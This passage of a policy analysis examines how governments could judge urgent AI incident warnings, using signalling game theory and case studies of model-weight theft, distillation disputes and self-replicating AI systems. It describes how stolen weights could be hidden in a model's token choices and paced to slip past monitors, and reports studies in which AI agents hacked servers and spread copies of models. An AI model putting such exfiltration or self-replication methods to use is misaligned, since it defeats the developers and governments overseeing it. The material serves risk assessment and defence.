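The sender can keep compensating until the officials catch 75 per cent of false alerts, by which point it is sending an alert every time. Beyond that, better detection helps the receiver and hurts the sender. Min and Ederer found that in this range the sender also starts to lie when the truth would seem to be in its interest. In the example, it would sometimes deny a real danger.

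A real government can rarely bind itself completely. Min and Ederer studied a version where the commitment holds only some of the time. They found that the sender can cancel out weak detection if its commitment is strong enough, and that better detection can sometimes hurt the receiver. This is a reason to look closely at automatic alerts in an incident channel. The receiver would need a say in where the sender sets the threshold.

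### Inspecting only some claims

Checking usually costs money and time, so the receiver has to choose which claims to check. Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, modelled a sender that always wants the strongest response and a receiver that can pay to learn whether a particular claim is true. When every severity is equally likely, the best equilibrium for the receiver divides hazards into three ranges:

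- Senders with grave hazards state the exact severity, truthfully.
- Senders with trivial hazards copy those exact claims.
- Senders with hazards in between say something vague but true.

The receiver inspects exact claims at random and never inspects vague ones. It inspects often enough to deter a sender with a moderate hazard from claiming a severe one, because the receiver would assume that a sender caught exaggerating had only a trivial hazard.

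Some lying must remain, because if nobody lied, the receiver would have no reason to pay for inspections, and without inspections every sender would lie. The arrangement works only if inspections are cheap enough and the receiver does not already expect a severe hazard. On average, what the receiver learns from inspections is worth exactly what they cost, so the receiver gains only because fear of inspection deters some lies.

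Sadakane and Tam also found that, at equal cost, an inspection that shows only whether a claim is true is better for the receiver than one that reveals the actual severity. If an inspection revealed the severity, a sender caught exaggerating would get the same response as if it had been honest, so it would lose nothing by trying. This result concerns deterring lies before an emergency, but a government already dealing with an attack on its hospitals would want to know how severe it is.

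Vague claims don't always come from honest senders. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2022), in *Lie Detection*, analysed a method used by investigators that relies on truth-tellers giving precise, checkable details, while liars sometimes stay vague to avoid exposure. In Sadakane and Tam's best equilibrium, however, liars give precise figures. A receiver that treated every vague warning as a lie would punish governments that honestly reported moderate hazards, and one that trusted every precise warning would be easy to fool.

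### Why the results differ

The four main models make different assumptions, and the assumptions explain most of the disagreement about whether checking leads to honesty.

| Model | What the sender wants | When it decides what to say | How lying is limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* | A stronger response than is best for the receiver, and stronger still when the hazard is worse | After learning the severity | Larger lies cost the sender more |
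| Balbuzanov | As above, with a small bias | After learning the severity | The receiver detects lies with a fixed probability |
| Min and Ederer | The same response whatever the truth | Before learning the facts | The receiver detects lies with a fixed probability |
| Sadakane and Tam | The strongest response, whatever the truth | After learning the severity | The receiver pays to check the claims it chooses |

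Partly shared interests matter most in Balbuzanov's model, where an extreme response would also hurt the sender, so the receiver can deter lying with a small chance of one. If the sender always wants the data centre shut down, that threat fails and the receiver can deter lying only by ignoring the sender. Commitment matters in Min and Ederer's model because the sender can adjust its whole pattern of warnings to the receiver's detector. Analysts should ask how much of the hazard the sender shares and whether it chose its warning rule before the event.

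In all the models with detection, the receiver either knows how often it catches lies or can choose how often to check. Officials will usually have to guess how often they catch lies, because they don't know about the ones they missed.

### Early warnings between rival AI laboratories

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies evidence passed between two competing AI laboratories. Each has a private system for detecting dangers in its models. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show the other its warning evidence. A laboratory may suspect that its competitor's warning is a trick to slow it down.

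In one result, both laboratories will act only if the risk is very high, because they fear losing their position in the race. Even compelling warnings then do not lead to joint action. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis is the tendency of some systems to stay in a state even after the conditions that produced it have changed. Better evidence helps little here, because the obstacle is the laboratories' high thresholds for acting.

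The other result concerns laboratories that choose which evidence to share so that a danger looks more severe. This can undermine trust in shared evidence, since every item may be genuine and still mislead. Suppose a laboratory runs ten tests that each give a random result between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The highest of the ten will average about 0.91, and a rival that saw only that result would think the danger grave. If the rival knew there were ten tests, unravelling would protect it, because it could ask for the other nine and draw its own conclusions from a refusal, but it usually won't know. The two sides could reduce the problem by agreeing beforehand on a list of tests and on reporting every result.

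The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence. A laboratory with a similar model could repeat the test on its own machines, so a competitor would gain little by exaggerating to it. Between governments, this depends on access to companies' models. Specialists at a Chinese institute who can't demand access to the best Chinese models may be far from verifying an American warning, even if a Chinese company could verify it in an afternoon.

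Escudé found a related limit on evidence that a sender gathers in private. Suppose both governments think there is a 25 per cent chance that a model could help to make a pathogen. The sender wants the receiver to take the danger seriously, but its test can prove only that the chance is at least 50 per cent. The receiver should take a pass to mean exactly 50 per cent, because a sender that can secretly stop investigating will do so as soon as it has enough evidence to pass. If a stricter test could prove a chance of at least 90 per cent, the receiver would think the danger more likely, and the sender could be better off too. Rivals might therefore both gain from agreeing on demanding tests.

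However, a rival that can nearly verify a warning is also close to the sender in capability. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled states racing to build a dangerous military technology. The states competed less when they learned that they were far apart in capability, but cut safety drastically when they learned that they were close. So the rival best able to believe a warning may also be the most tempted to race after reading it. A sender that expects this has a strong reason to withhold proof, so its silence is weaker evidence that the danger is mild or invented.

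Faster checking can also delay action. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes a model of two racing AI firms that can each stop. When each firm can quickly see whether the other has stopped, it loses little by waiting for confirmation, and with moderate trust both may wait instead of stopping immediately. With even faster detection, stopping works again. If the three-in-the-morning message had proposed that both governments disconnect their machines that night, moderately good monitoring might have led each to wait for the other to go first.

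### Choosing between disclosure and cheap talk

For any claim about a hazard that could harm the receiver, the choice depends on what a lying sender could have sent before the receiver's deadline, T.

1. If a liar could not have produced the material, use disclosure theory. When the material doesn't arrive, estimate q, the chance that the sender has it, and k, the cost of showing it. Read silence as bad news for the sender's case only to the extent that q is high and k is low.
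2. If a liar could have sent the same thing at no cost, and the receiver has no real chance of catching it, use cheap-talk analysis.
3. If lying is costly or the receiver might catch it, start with the cheap-talk answer. Expect more honesty than that only if the bias is small and the receiver has some idea of how often it catches lies. If the sender set its warning rule in advance, assume that it allowed for the receiver's detector.

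The same claim can call for cheap-talk analysis if officials must decide by breakfast and disclosure theory if they can wait until midnight. If the sender still hasn't handed over the attack tool by midnight, the officials should ask what the sender would have had to give up or risk by doing so.

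## Sorting the theft of model weights

Of the four kinds of event, the theft of model weights may leave a foreign government the least evidence to examine. A model's weights are billions of numbers in ordinary files that can be copied exactly, so the thief's model works as well as the developer's.

The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. Customers use the model on the developer's machines, so the developer can refuse their questions, look for misuse and close their accounts. A thief can run the copy on other machines and retrain it to drop its safeguards. People already remove safeguards this way from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the New York University cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos called the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless".

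If the weights take up one terabyte, copying them at 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours. Since the originals stay in place, the developer can learn of the theft only from records of who opened the files, unusual data traffic out of its network, or a copy that turns up elsewhere.

### How well a developer could stop or detect a theft

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published the standard study of the problem in 2024. In it, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each method of stealing weights. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, puts the number of distinct methods at 38. The study also defines five security levels, according to whom a developer's defences would probably stop:

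1. amateurs
2. professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
4. most standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies and their equals
5. most of those agencies' top-priority operations

In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. If the report is right, an official who hears of a theft from either company cannot assume that a state did it, because a capable gang or a dishonest employee might have done it. A theft from a developer at level 4 would point much more strongly to a state.

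A developer that monitors its network should notice a terabyte going to an unknown address, but a thief who controlled one of its servers could hide the weights in the large volume of text that a popular model sends out every day. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies this method. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the server uses a random number to pick one. A corrupted server could instead pick among the likely tokens according to a secret code, so that an answer about gardening reads normally but also carries a few bits of the weights.

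One defence is a second, trusted server that replays the conversation with the same random numbers and checks whether it would have picked the same tokens. The two servers sometimes disagree even when nobody is cheating, because chips round numbers differently, and a careful thief can hide stolen data among those disagreements. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the check cut the information a thief could smuggle out to less than 0.5 per cent. With the check in place, a thief who could otherwise extract a one-terabyte model through its normal traffic in about a day would need an estimated 200 days or more.

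A thief facing such a check must either move fast and get caught or move slowly and end up with an old model. Some thefts may be too fast for anyone to stop. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. At 100 megabits a second, each server would finish its share of a one-terabyte model in eight seconds.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, detect slow theft by adding up weak evidence across many answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that one honest answer in 100 contains a mismatch and that a leak raises this to two in 100. A single mismatch is then weak evidence of a leak, so the monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1, doubles with each mismatched answer and shrinks by about 1 per cent with each matching one. On an honest server, the chance that the score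 ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000. On the leaking server, the score would typically reach 1,000 after about 1,800 answers. This limit on false alarms depends on the honest mismatch rate staying the same as when the developer measured it.

These monitors cover only one route for theft. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, notes that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, and someone who copied a laptop would not touch the monitored servers. An alarm would also be less convincing to a foreign ministry than to the developer, because the ministry has only the developer's word for the score.

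### Thefts in the public record

As of early December 2026, no public report confirms that anyone stole the weights of a leading developer's closed model in 2025 or 2026. The closest cases involved other kinds of secrets.

In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing more than 2,000 documents about the company's AI chips and data-centre software. The Hacker News' *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing 2,000 AI Trade Secrets for China Startup* (2026) describes how he pasted material into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. The copying ended in April 2023, but Google discovered it only late that year, after learning that he had presented his startup to investors in China.

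Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that a judge upheld the trade-secret conviction but overturned the espionage verdict, finding too little evidence that the engineer had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. Prosecutors with years to investigate and the power to demand records could prove the theft but not a state's part in it, and a foreign ministry with a few hours would do no better.

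Another case came to light because the people involved showed it off. In April 2026, members of a private online group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased Anthropic model, through the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor. They backed up their account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The demonstration showed that they could use the model but not whether they had its weights, since a model gives the same answers whether it runs on someone else's server or from stolen weights. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems.

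Two further allegations remain unproved. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, said he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were inside both companies (NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*), but nobody outside the companies can test his estimate.

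The recorder case also shows why weights are easier to trace than ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that know-how is spread over code, documents and people's heads, and a brief conversation can give some of it away. Stolen weights are at least a file that someone could find and compare.

### Grading the claims

A warning about stolen weights usually contains four claims. The grades in this section assume that the receiver is not the thief and that nobody has yet found a copy.

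| Claim | Grade in the first hours | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone took the weights | Unprovable, or provable in part if the developer had been publishing hashes of its logs | A copy turns up |
| A named group did it | Unprovable | Arrests, or use of the copy; a hidden sponsor may stay hidden |
| The model can do serious harm | Provable, if the sender lets the receiver test it | The receiver obtains a copy |
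| The thieves can remove the safeguards | Visible | Nothing needs to |

The receiver can settle the claim about safeguards without help by removing them from an open-weight model in its own laboratory. Removing safeguards only releases abilities a model already has, so the seriousness of the theft depends on what the stolen model can do. If the developer sells access to that model, the receiver can start testing it at once, but only in the version that refuses dangerous requests.

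### What a foreign state could match, and what the owner would reveal

Suppose the receiver's police find a suspicious file on a rented server. The owner can help to identify it in several ways.

It can send the hash of its own file, which reveals almost nothing but identifies only an unaltered copy.

The receiver could also pick 10,000 positions in the file at random and ask the owner for its weights at those positions. If they matched the receiver's file, that would be overwhelming evidence that the two files hold the same model. A one-terabyte file holds 500 billion weights at two bytes each, so the owner would have revealed only one in 50 million. This can work even after light retraining, which makes the hash fail but leaves most weights close to their original values.

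The owner and the receiver can also run the same questions with the same random numbers and compare the answers. Rinberg and colleagues describe a method of this sort that could tell a model from a compressed version of itself within 300 tokens. An exact copy would pass quickly, but a copy compressed by the thief would fail, and the receiver would have to judge whether its answers were close enough. Similar answers are weaker evidence than matching weights, because a model trained on the original's output may also give similar answers.

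A zero-knowledge proof, which shows without revealing the inputs that someone did a calculation correctly, would in principle protect the owner best. According to Rinberg and colleagues, proofs for models the size of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. At 1,000 seconds per token, proving a 100-token answer would take about 28 hours.

The receiver should ask for the owner's numbers or answers before showing the owner the file. A match then shows whose model the file contains, but not that anyone stole it. The owner could have sold the copy, lost it through carelessness or planted it.

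If nobody has found a copy, the owner has to reveal far more to prove the theft. It would have to open its logs, explain how the intruder got in and perhaps expose an intelligence source. Showing how its monitor works would also teach a rival how slowly to copy the next model's weights to avoid detection. The cost of showing evidence, k, is therefore high, so a refusal to show it is only weak evidence that the theft did not happen.

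### When the receiver is the thief

Suppose the warning goes to a government whose intelligence service copied the weights. The service already knows about the theft and who did it, and it will soon know what the model can do. From the warning, it learns only that the owner has noticed, and perhaps something about how. It may then move the copy.

The theft of model weights is a one-sided hazard, because the owner loses and the receiver gains. The message is an accusation, and it can change the receiver's behaviour only if it comes with an offer or a threat. The earlier formula for payment also covers threats if p is the value of the sanctions the receiver avoids with each unit of cooperation. Officials who want the copy deleted should focus on whether the threat is credible.

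The foreign ministry may not know what its own spies did, so the people who read the message may learn something from it. The thief also has a stake if criminals might steal its copy of the weights, and a sender could usefully warn about that danger while accusing it of the theft.

An innocent government may get the same message by mistake, and its denial would be as unprovable as the one in the three-in-the-morning message.

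### When criminals are the thieves

If a gang has the weights and could attack hospitals in both countries, the hazard is shared, and cheap-talk analysis may apply to the owner's claim about severity until the receiver has tested the model. How much the receiver can learn from that claim depends on whether the owner tends to play down its loss or exaggerate it.

Companies have strong reasons to play down a theft, since admitting it may cost them customers and attract regulators' attention. After hackers got into an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023, the company told its staff and board but not the public, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. The New York Times made the breach public. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, noted in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed that models had escaped containment.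 It added that the other developers' silence did not necessarily mean they had had no similar incidents.

Governments have a further reason not to warn a capable rival, which might find the stolen copy and keep it. An owner that sends a warning anyway has probably judged the danger serious enough to accept that risk. Once it has decided to ask for help, it may have an incentive to exaggerate, because an alarming description is more likely to get a data centre closed quickly.

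So the most likely pattern is silence about small losses and some exaggeration of large ones. The two tendencies can also come from different parties. Suppose the receiver's stake is 1, and the company wants a response 0.1 weaker than the receiver's best one, while the company's government wants a response 0.2 stronger. If the government knew the severity exactly, it could send two messages, but "mild" would cover only severities below 0.1. The receiver's expected squared error would be 0.061.

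Now suppose the government knows only what the company tells it. The company says "mild" up to a severity of 0.7 and "grave" above that. The government does best to repeat the company's message unchanged. After "mild" it would like a response of 0.55, and repeating "mild" gets 0.35, which is closer than the 0.85 it would get by saying "grave". The receiver's expected squared error falls to 0.031. In this example the company's evasiveness helps the foreign receiver, because it leaves the company's own government too poorly informed to exaggerate a little. The result depends on everyone knowing both biases, so it is only a reason to ask who told the sender what.

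### When a third state is the thief

If another government took the weights, the receiver's stake depends on its relations with that government. A neighbour in a border dispute with the thief may be in more danger than the owner, while an ally of the thief may be in no danger and might hope for access to the weights.

The claim about who is to blame needs the most suspicion, since the owner may want to drive two partners apart. But the receiver may be able to check this claim if it has sources inside the accused government that the owner lacks.

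Governments can also overstate weak evidence when they share it with each other. In the recorder case, prosecutors argued for keeping the engineer in custody because he had "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. This does not show that anyone in Saudi Arabia wanted the recordings, but officials hurrying to warn a third government could easily turn it into a claim that Saudi Arabia was behind them.

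### The dispute over distillation

The United States has also accused Chinese companies of copying American models without taking any weights, through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports the allegation that the companies had sent millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024, through many accounts and middlemen to avoid notice. *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) reports that the officials said this was "likely with Chinese government awareness".

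China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral, commonly used technique, said some American firms had distilled Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

Nobody had to respond to this within hours, so it was not an AI emergency, but the same two questions apply. The claim that Chinese developers train on the output of American models can be checked. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found descriptions of the practice, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and built 10,750 training examples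 for an Alibaba model. The ministry defended the technique in its statement and did not say that the six firms had avoided it.

The claims about scale and deceit rest mostly on the American developers' own records. In February Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. That is under 700 exchanges per account on average, which would not look odd for a busy customer. The pattern appears only when someone links the accounts, and Anthropic holds the data needed to link them. Beijing could check the claims by questioning its companies.

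Beijing's part cannot be proved. The agencies wrote that political leaders tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it. The documents Reuters reviewed show that officials encouraged distillation, but not that they approved of fraudulent accounts.

Better records cannot settle whether any of this is theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, defended ordinary distillation in July but condemned the "large-scale, covert" kind. Some legal specialists doubt that distillation alone amounts to theft (Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?*). The two governments disagree mainly about which kinds of distillation count as theft.

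The harm falls only on the United States and its allies. American companies may lose sales, and the agencies added that distillation strengthens Chinese military and hacking capabilities. Washington's rivalry gain is also positive, since any Chinese curb on distillation would slow Chinese developers whether or not the accounts were fraudulent. The dispute therefore belongs under bargaining, and both governments have treated it that way. Bessent raised the prospect of sanctions in July. At talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no commitments.

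Distillation also differs from weight theft because it cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities and leaves no copied file whose hash an inspector could match.

On 20 September, twelve days after the accusation, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a system for notifying China of AI incidents. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, quoted in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, said the two countries would not need to trust each other before setting up such a system, only to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities. A warning that a gang has stolen weights may describe a vulnerability that China shares, but a complaint about distillation does not. Chinese officials who had just rejected the complaint could easily mistake the warning for another complaint. It would help if the American message began with the Chinese equipment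 at risk and used the word "stolen" only later.

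## Sorting a self-replicating AI system loose online

A self-replicating system finds its own machines to run on, whereas a thief who copies a model's weights has to find machines for them. A government that closes one data centre may therefore leave thousands of copies of the system running elsewhere.

Such a system would have to do three things without human help. It would have to obtain computing power by renting machines or breaking into them. It would have to copy its weights and the software that runs them to a new machine and start the copy there. It would also have to keep running once owners and security companies began looking for it.

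The longer a copy persists, the more times it can try to replicate. An outbreak grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before somebody shuts it down. If 6 per cent of attempts succeed, each copy must last long enough to make at least 17 attempts.

### What systems can already do

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures these abilities with 86 tasks. *RepliBench*, the paper that introduced the tasks, covers four skills: obtaining resources, copying out the weights, setting up on new machines and staying there. The testers work in a sealed environment and, where they can, simulate outside services such as cloud providers. The first five models they tested could rent cloud machines and write self-spreading programs, but struggled to pass identity checks or set up agents that would last. The paper concluded that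 none was yet a credible threat.

Scores on such tests can overstate how reliably a model succeeds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only about 7% of the time has that chance.

Success rates in UK AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which includes results from the third quarter of 2025, says the underlying abilities are improving "only in controlled, simplified environments". A model that passes tests of the separate steps may also fail to complete the whole sequence.

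*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American group Palisade Research, tested whether an AI agent could complete the whole sequence of breaking into a server, installing a model there and getting the copy to answer questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of runs. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 per cent of the runs it did not refuse. Both installed Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, rather than their own weights, which outsiders cannot download.

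Qwen models could copy their own weights, but succeeded in at most 33 per cent of runs. In one trial, a Qwen model started in Canada and left working copies in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. The largest Qwen model took full control of the server in 64 per cent of runs, but only 19 per cent ended with a working copy. The rate fell to 9 per cent when a copy attacked the next server and to 6 per cent at the one after that. The servers were also easy targets, each with one common type of weakness and no defences, and the researchers had told the agent to replicate.

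The Qwen models ran on expensive data-centre chips. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether cheap household devices would be enough. They split a Google model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, and it ran slowly. They also planted a worm, a program that spreads between computers by itself, in a simulated network of eight machines. Of the open-weight models they tested in that network, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman wrote that stronger models could also complete the whole sequence in their simplified tests. Small models could do many of the steps but not the whole sequence, though Zhou and Freeman expected them to match GLM-5.2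 by the end of 2026. When small models left notes for later copies, success at one setup task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent.

Critics had good reason to doubt how much this proves. Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs and that the target machines required no password (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" (Geo News, 2026, *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*). However, the research group behind the cleverhans website separately built a prototype AI worm from small, free models.

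No public account up to early December 2026 documents an AI system that spread its own weights from machine to machine outside a test. Outside experts still treated this as a future event in Bonifacic (2026), *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, published at the end of October. The AI agents under test that summer broke into systems but did not spread copies of themselves. In November Google described attackers whose AI framework wrote and launched attacks without a human operating it. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that the framework ran on the attackers' own server and does not mention it copying itself.

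### Three moments in an outbreak

A warning about such a system makes different claims at different times, and the receiver's ability to check them changes.

| Claim | Before it spreads | While it spreads | After containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies are running outside anyone's control | Unprovable | Visible | The sender now claims the opposite, that none remains: unprovable |
| The system can copy itself without help | Provable, if the sender lets the receiver test it | Visible | Visible, if the receiver kept a copy |
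| Nobody released it on purpose | Unprovable | Unprovable | Unprovable |

Suppose a developer's records show that a model under test copied its weights to a rented server abroad, and the developer has since lost track of the server. The developer tells its government, which warns other governments. A foreign ministry that receives the warning can run similar open-weight models in its own laboratory to learn what such systems can do. It cannot check that this one has escaped, because its instruments would not detect a single copy on a single server. Signed logs would help only if the developer had already been publishing their hashes. However, if the sender knows the server's address and it is in the receiver's country, police can go there and check the claim at once.

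Once copies are on machines in several countries, the receiver's engineers can examine one themselves. Large copies are also hard to move without being noticed. At two bytes each, the weights of a model with 27 billion parameters fill 54 gigabytes, which take over an hour to move at 100 megabits a second. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expected such transfers to be noticeable on a monitored company network. The owner of a hijacked cloud account may first notice the intrusion from the bill. Help Net Security reports that thieves who break into such accounts to use AI models have run up charges of more than $100,000 in a day. Few people monitor a television box, so copies there could go unnoticed for much longer.

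Officials can identify the system from a captured copy, but the copy may mislead them about who launched it. In the Palisade tests, an American model broke into the server and left a Chinese model, Qwen, running there. Officials in Washington who found Qwen on American machines might blame China, and officials in Beijing who found it on Chinese machines might assume it was a domestic problem. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so matching its hash identifies the file but not the person who started it. In the Palisade trial across four countries, each copy also carried the original instruction. An instruction to spread would be good evidence that a person wanted this, but a careful culprit could delete it or write a false one.

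Finding and removing copies cannot establish that none remain, which is what the sender wants to announce after containment. Suppose an outbreak reached 133,000 copies and responders had an equal, independent chance of missing each one. If that chance were one in a thousand, about 133 copies would survive. For a 95 per cent chance that none survived, it would have to be no more than about four in ten million.

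### What responders need to know first

In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) discuss cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. They warn that containment may fail if the system gains control over significant resources before anyone detects it. Responders therefore first need to know how much computing power the system already controls and where, then which model it is, how to recognise a copy, and what it can do. Knowing who is to blame matters for retaliation but will not help engineers find more copies.

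The sender will often lack part of this information. The RAND report found that detection depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside validation, and that models may behave differently in testing than in use. A developer may know which model escaped but not where it went, while a foreign cloud company can see unusual activity on its machines without knowing the cause. The receiver may therefore have the more urgent information, so a useful warning would ask for it as well as give instructions.

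Developers may also not be watching closely for such an escape. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic dropped autonomous replication from the abilities that trigger one of its safeguard tiers, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not hold up releases. The RAND report found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. A government might therefore hear of an escape only after the developer had spent days debating whether it counted as one. The report recommends that governments track computing resources and consider mandatory incident reporting.

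### Estimating the stakes

Of the four kinds of event, an outbreak is the most likely to harm rivals together. The ransomware worm WannaCry did so in May 2017, locking the files on infected Windows computers and demanding payment. Within two days, Europol, the EU's police agency, counted more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries, including English hospitals and the Russian interior ministry. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, so the harm fell mainly on organisations that had not installed it.

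A self-replicating AI system would differ from WannaCry in several ways that matter for a warning:

- WannaCry announced itself with a ransom demand on the screen, so every victim knew within minutes. An AI system that wanted only computing power might give no sign.
- WannaCry relied on one weakness, so one repair protected a computer. The agents in the Palisade tests found a different weakness on each server, and one small model in Anthropic's tests set itself up on eight of nine types of hardware. A state that has repaired its machines against one attack may still be exposed to the next.
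- A researcher slowed WannaCry by registering a web address that each copy looked up before spreading. A system that carries its own weights may depend on nothing that one person could switch off or block.
- WannaCry was only a few megabytes and could run on an ordinary computer. An AI system needs much more memory, which limits the number of machines it can use.

Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that Zhou and Freeman used for their estimates, suggests an upper range for how many copies of a model could run on household hardware. It infected more than two million devices at its peak, most of them off-brand Android TV boxes, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026). If each copy needed 15 boxes, two million boxes would hold about 133,000 copies. Zhou and Freeman called their estimate rough because it came from one type of gadget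 and one past network. Hackers controlled Kimwolf, so police had people to look for.

Exposure would still differ between states. A system that needs data-centre chips would mostly harm countries that own many of them, above all the United States and China. One that runs on household devices would spread most in countries with many cheap devices that nobody repairs. The copies could also harm machines other than the ones they run on. Bonifacic recalls that in 2016 hackers used the Mirai network of hijacked devices to cause outages in the United States and parts of Europe.

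A national network that filters foreign traffic, as China's does, might delay the first copies. It would also stop a copy from downloading its weights from a blocked foreign site. But once a copy carrying its own weights gets inside, it can spread between domestic machines without crossing the filter again. A government that trusts its filter too much will underestimate its own risk and may ignore a warning it should heed.

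### Why a warning might look like a cover story

The Palisade paper treats deliberate release by people and a system spreading on its own as separate threats, but both could leave the same files on a foreign server. A state that released such a system on purpose would have reason to claim it was an accident, and might send the first warning to look innocent. Working out who is responsible is slow even for a worm that everyone can examine. The US government did not publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry until December 2017, seven months after the attack.

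The response the sender asks for can make the receiver more suspicious. If the sender offers a program that finds and deletes copies of the system, the receiver would have to run a rival's software on its most important machines. Disconnecting data centres would also interrupt the receiver's AI research. The sender can reduce both worries by providing hashes and addresses that the receiver can use with its own tools, and by disconnecting its own machines of the same kinds.

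Handing over the means to find copies is also some evidence of innocence, since a guilty state would lose its weapon by doing so. Suppose officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that the release was deliberate, or odds of 1 to 4, and that an innocent government is four times as likely as a guilty one to hand over the data. The odds then fall to 1 to 16, or about 6 per cent. A guilty state could still reveal one version and keep another, so officials should be cautious about the factor of four.

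### How long cheap-talk analysis applies

Cheap-talk analysis applies to the claim about severity from the moment the sender gives its warning until the receiver can examine a copy. Let d be the time the number of copies takes to double, e the receiver's share of the copies, and m the number in its territory at which someone there would notice. Starting from one copy, the receiver will see the outbreak for itself after

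d × log₂(m/e),

where log₂(m/e) is the number of doublings needed to get from 1 to m/e.

Zhou and Freeman expected a doubling time of days. If it is three days, and the receiver has a fifth of the copies and notices once it has 100, the outbreak has to reach 500 copies before the receiver can confirm a warning itself. Growing from one copy to 500 takes nine doublings, or about 27 days. If the sender discovers the escape after ten days and warns the receiver, the receiver has to rely on the sender's word for another 17. If doubling took an hour, roughly as long as each jump took in the Palisade trial, the outbreak would reach 500 copies in about nine hours.

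At a doubling time of three days, the number of copies grows fivefold each week that the receiver waits to see them for itself. The severity claim therefore can't be proved in time for a decision this week, even though the severity will be visible next month.

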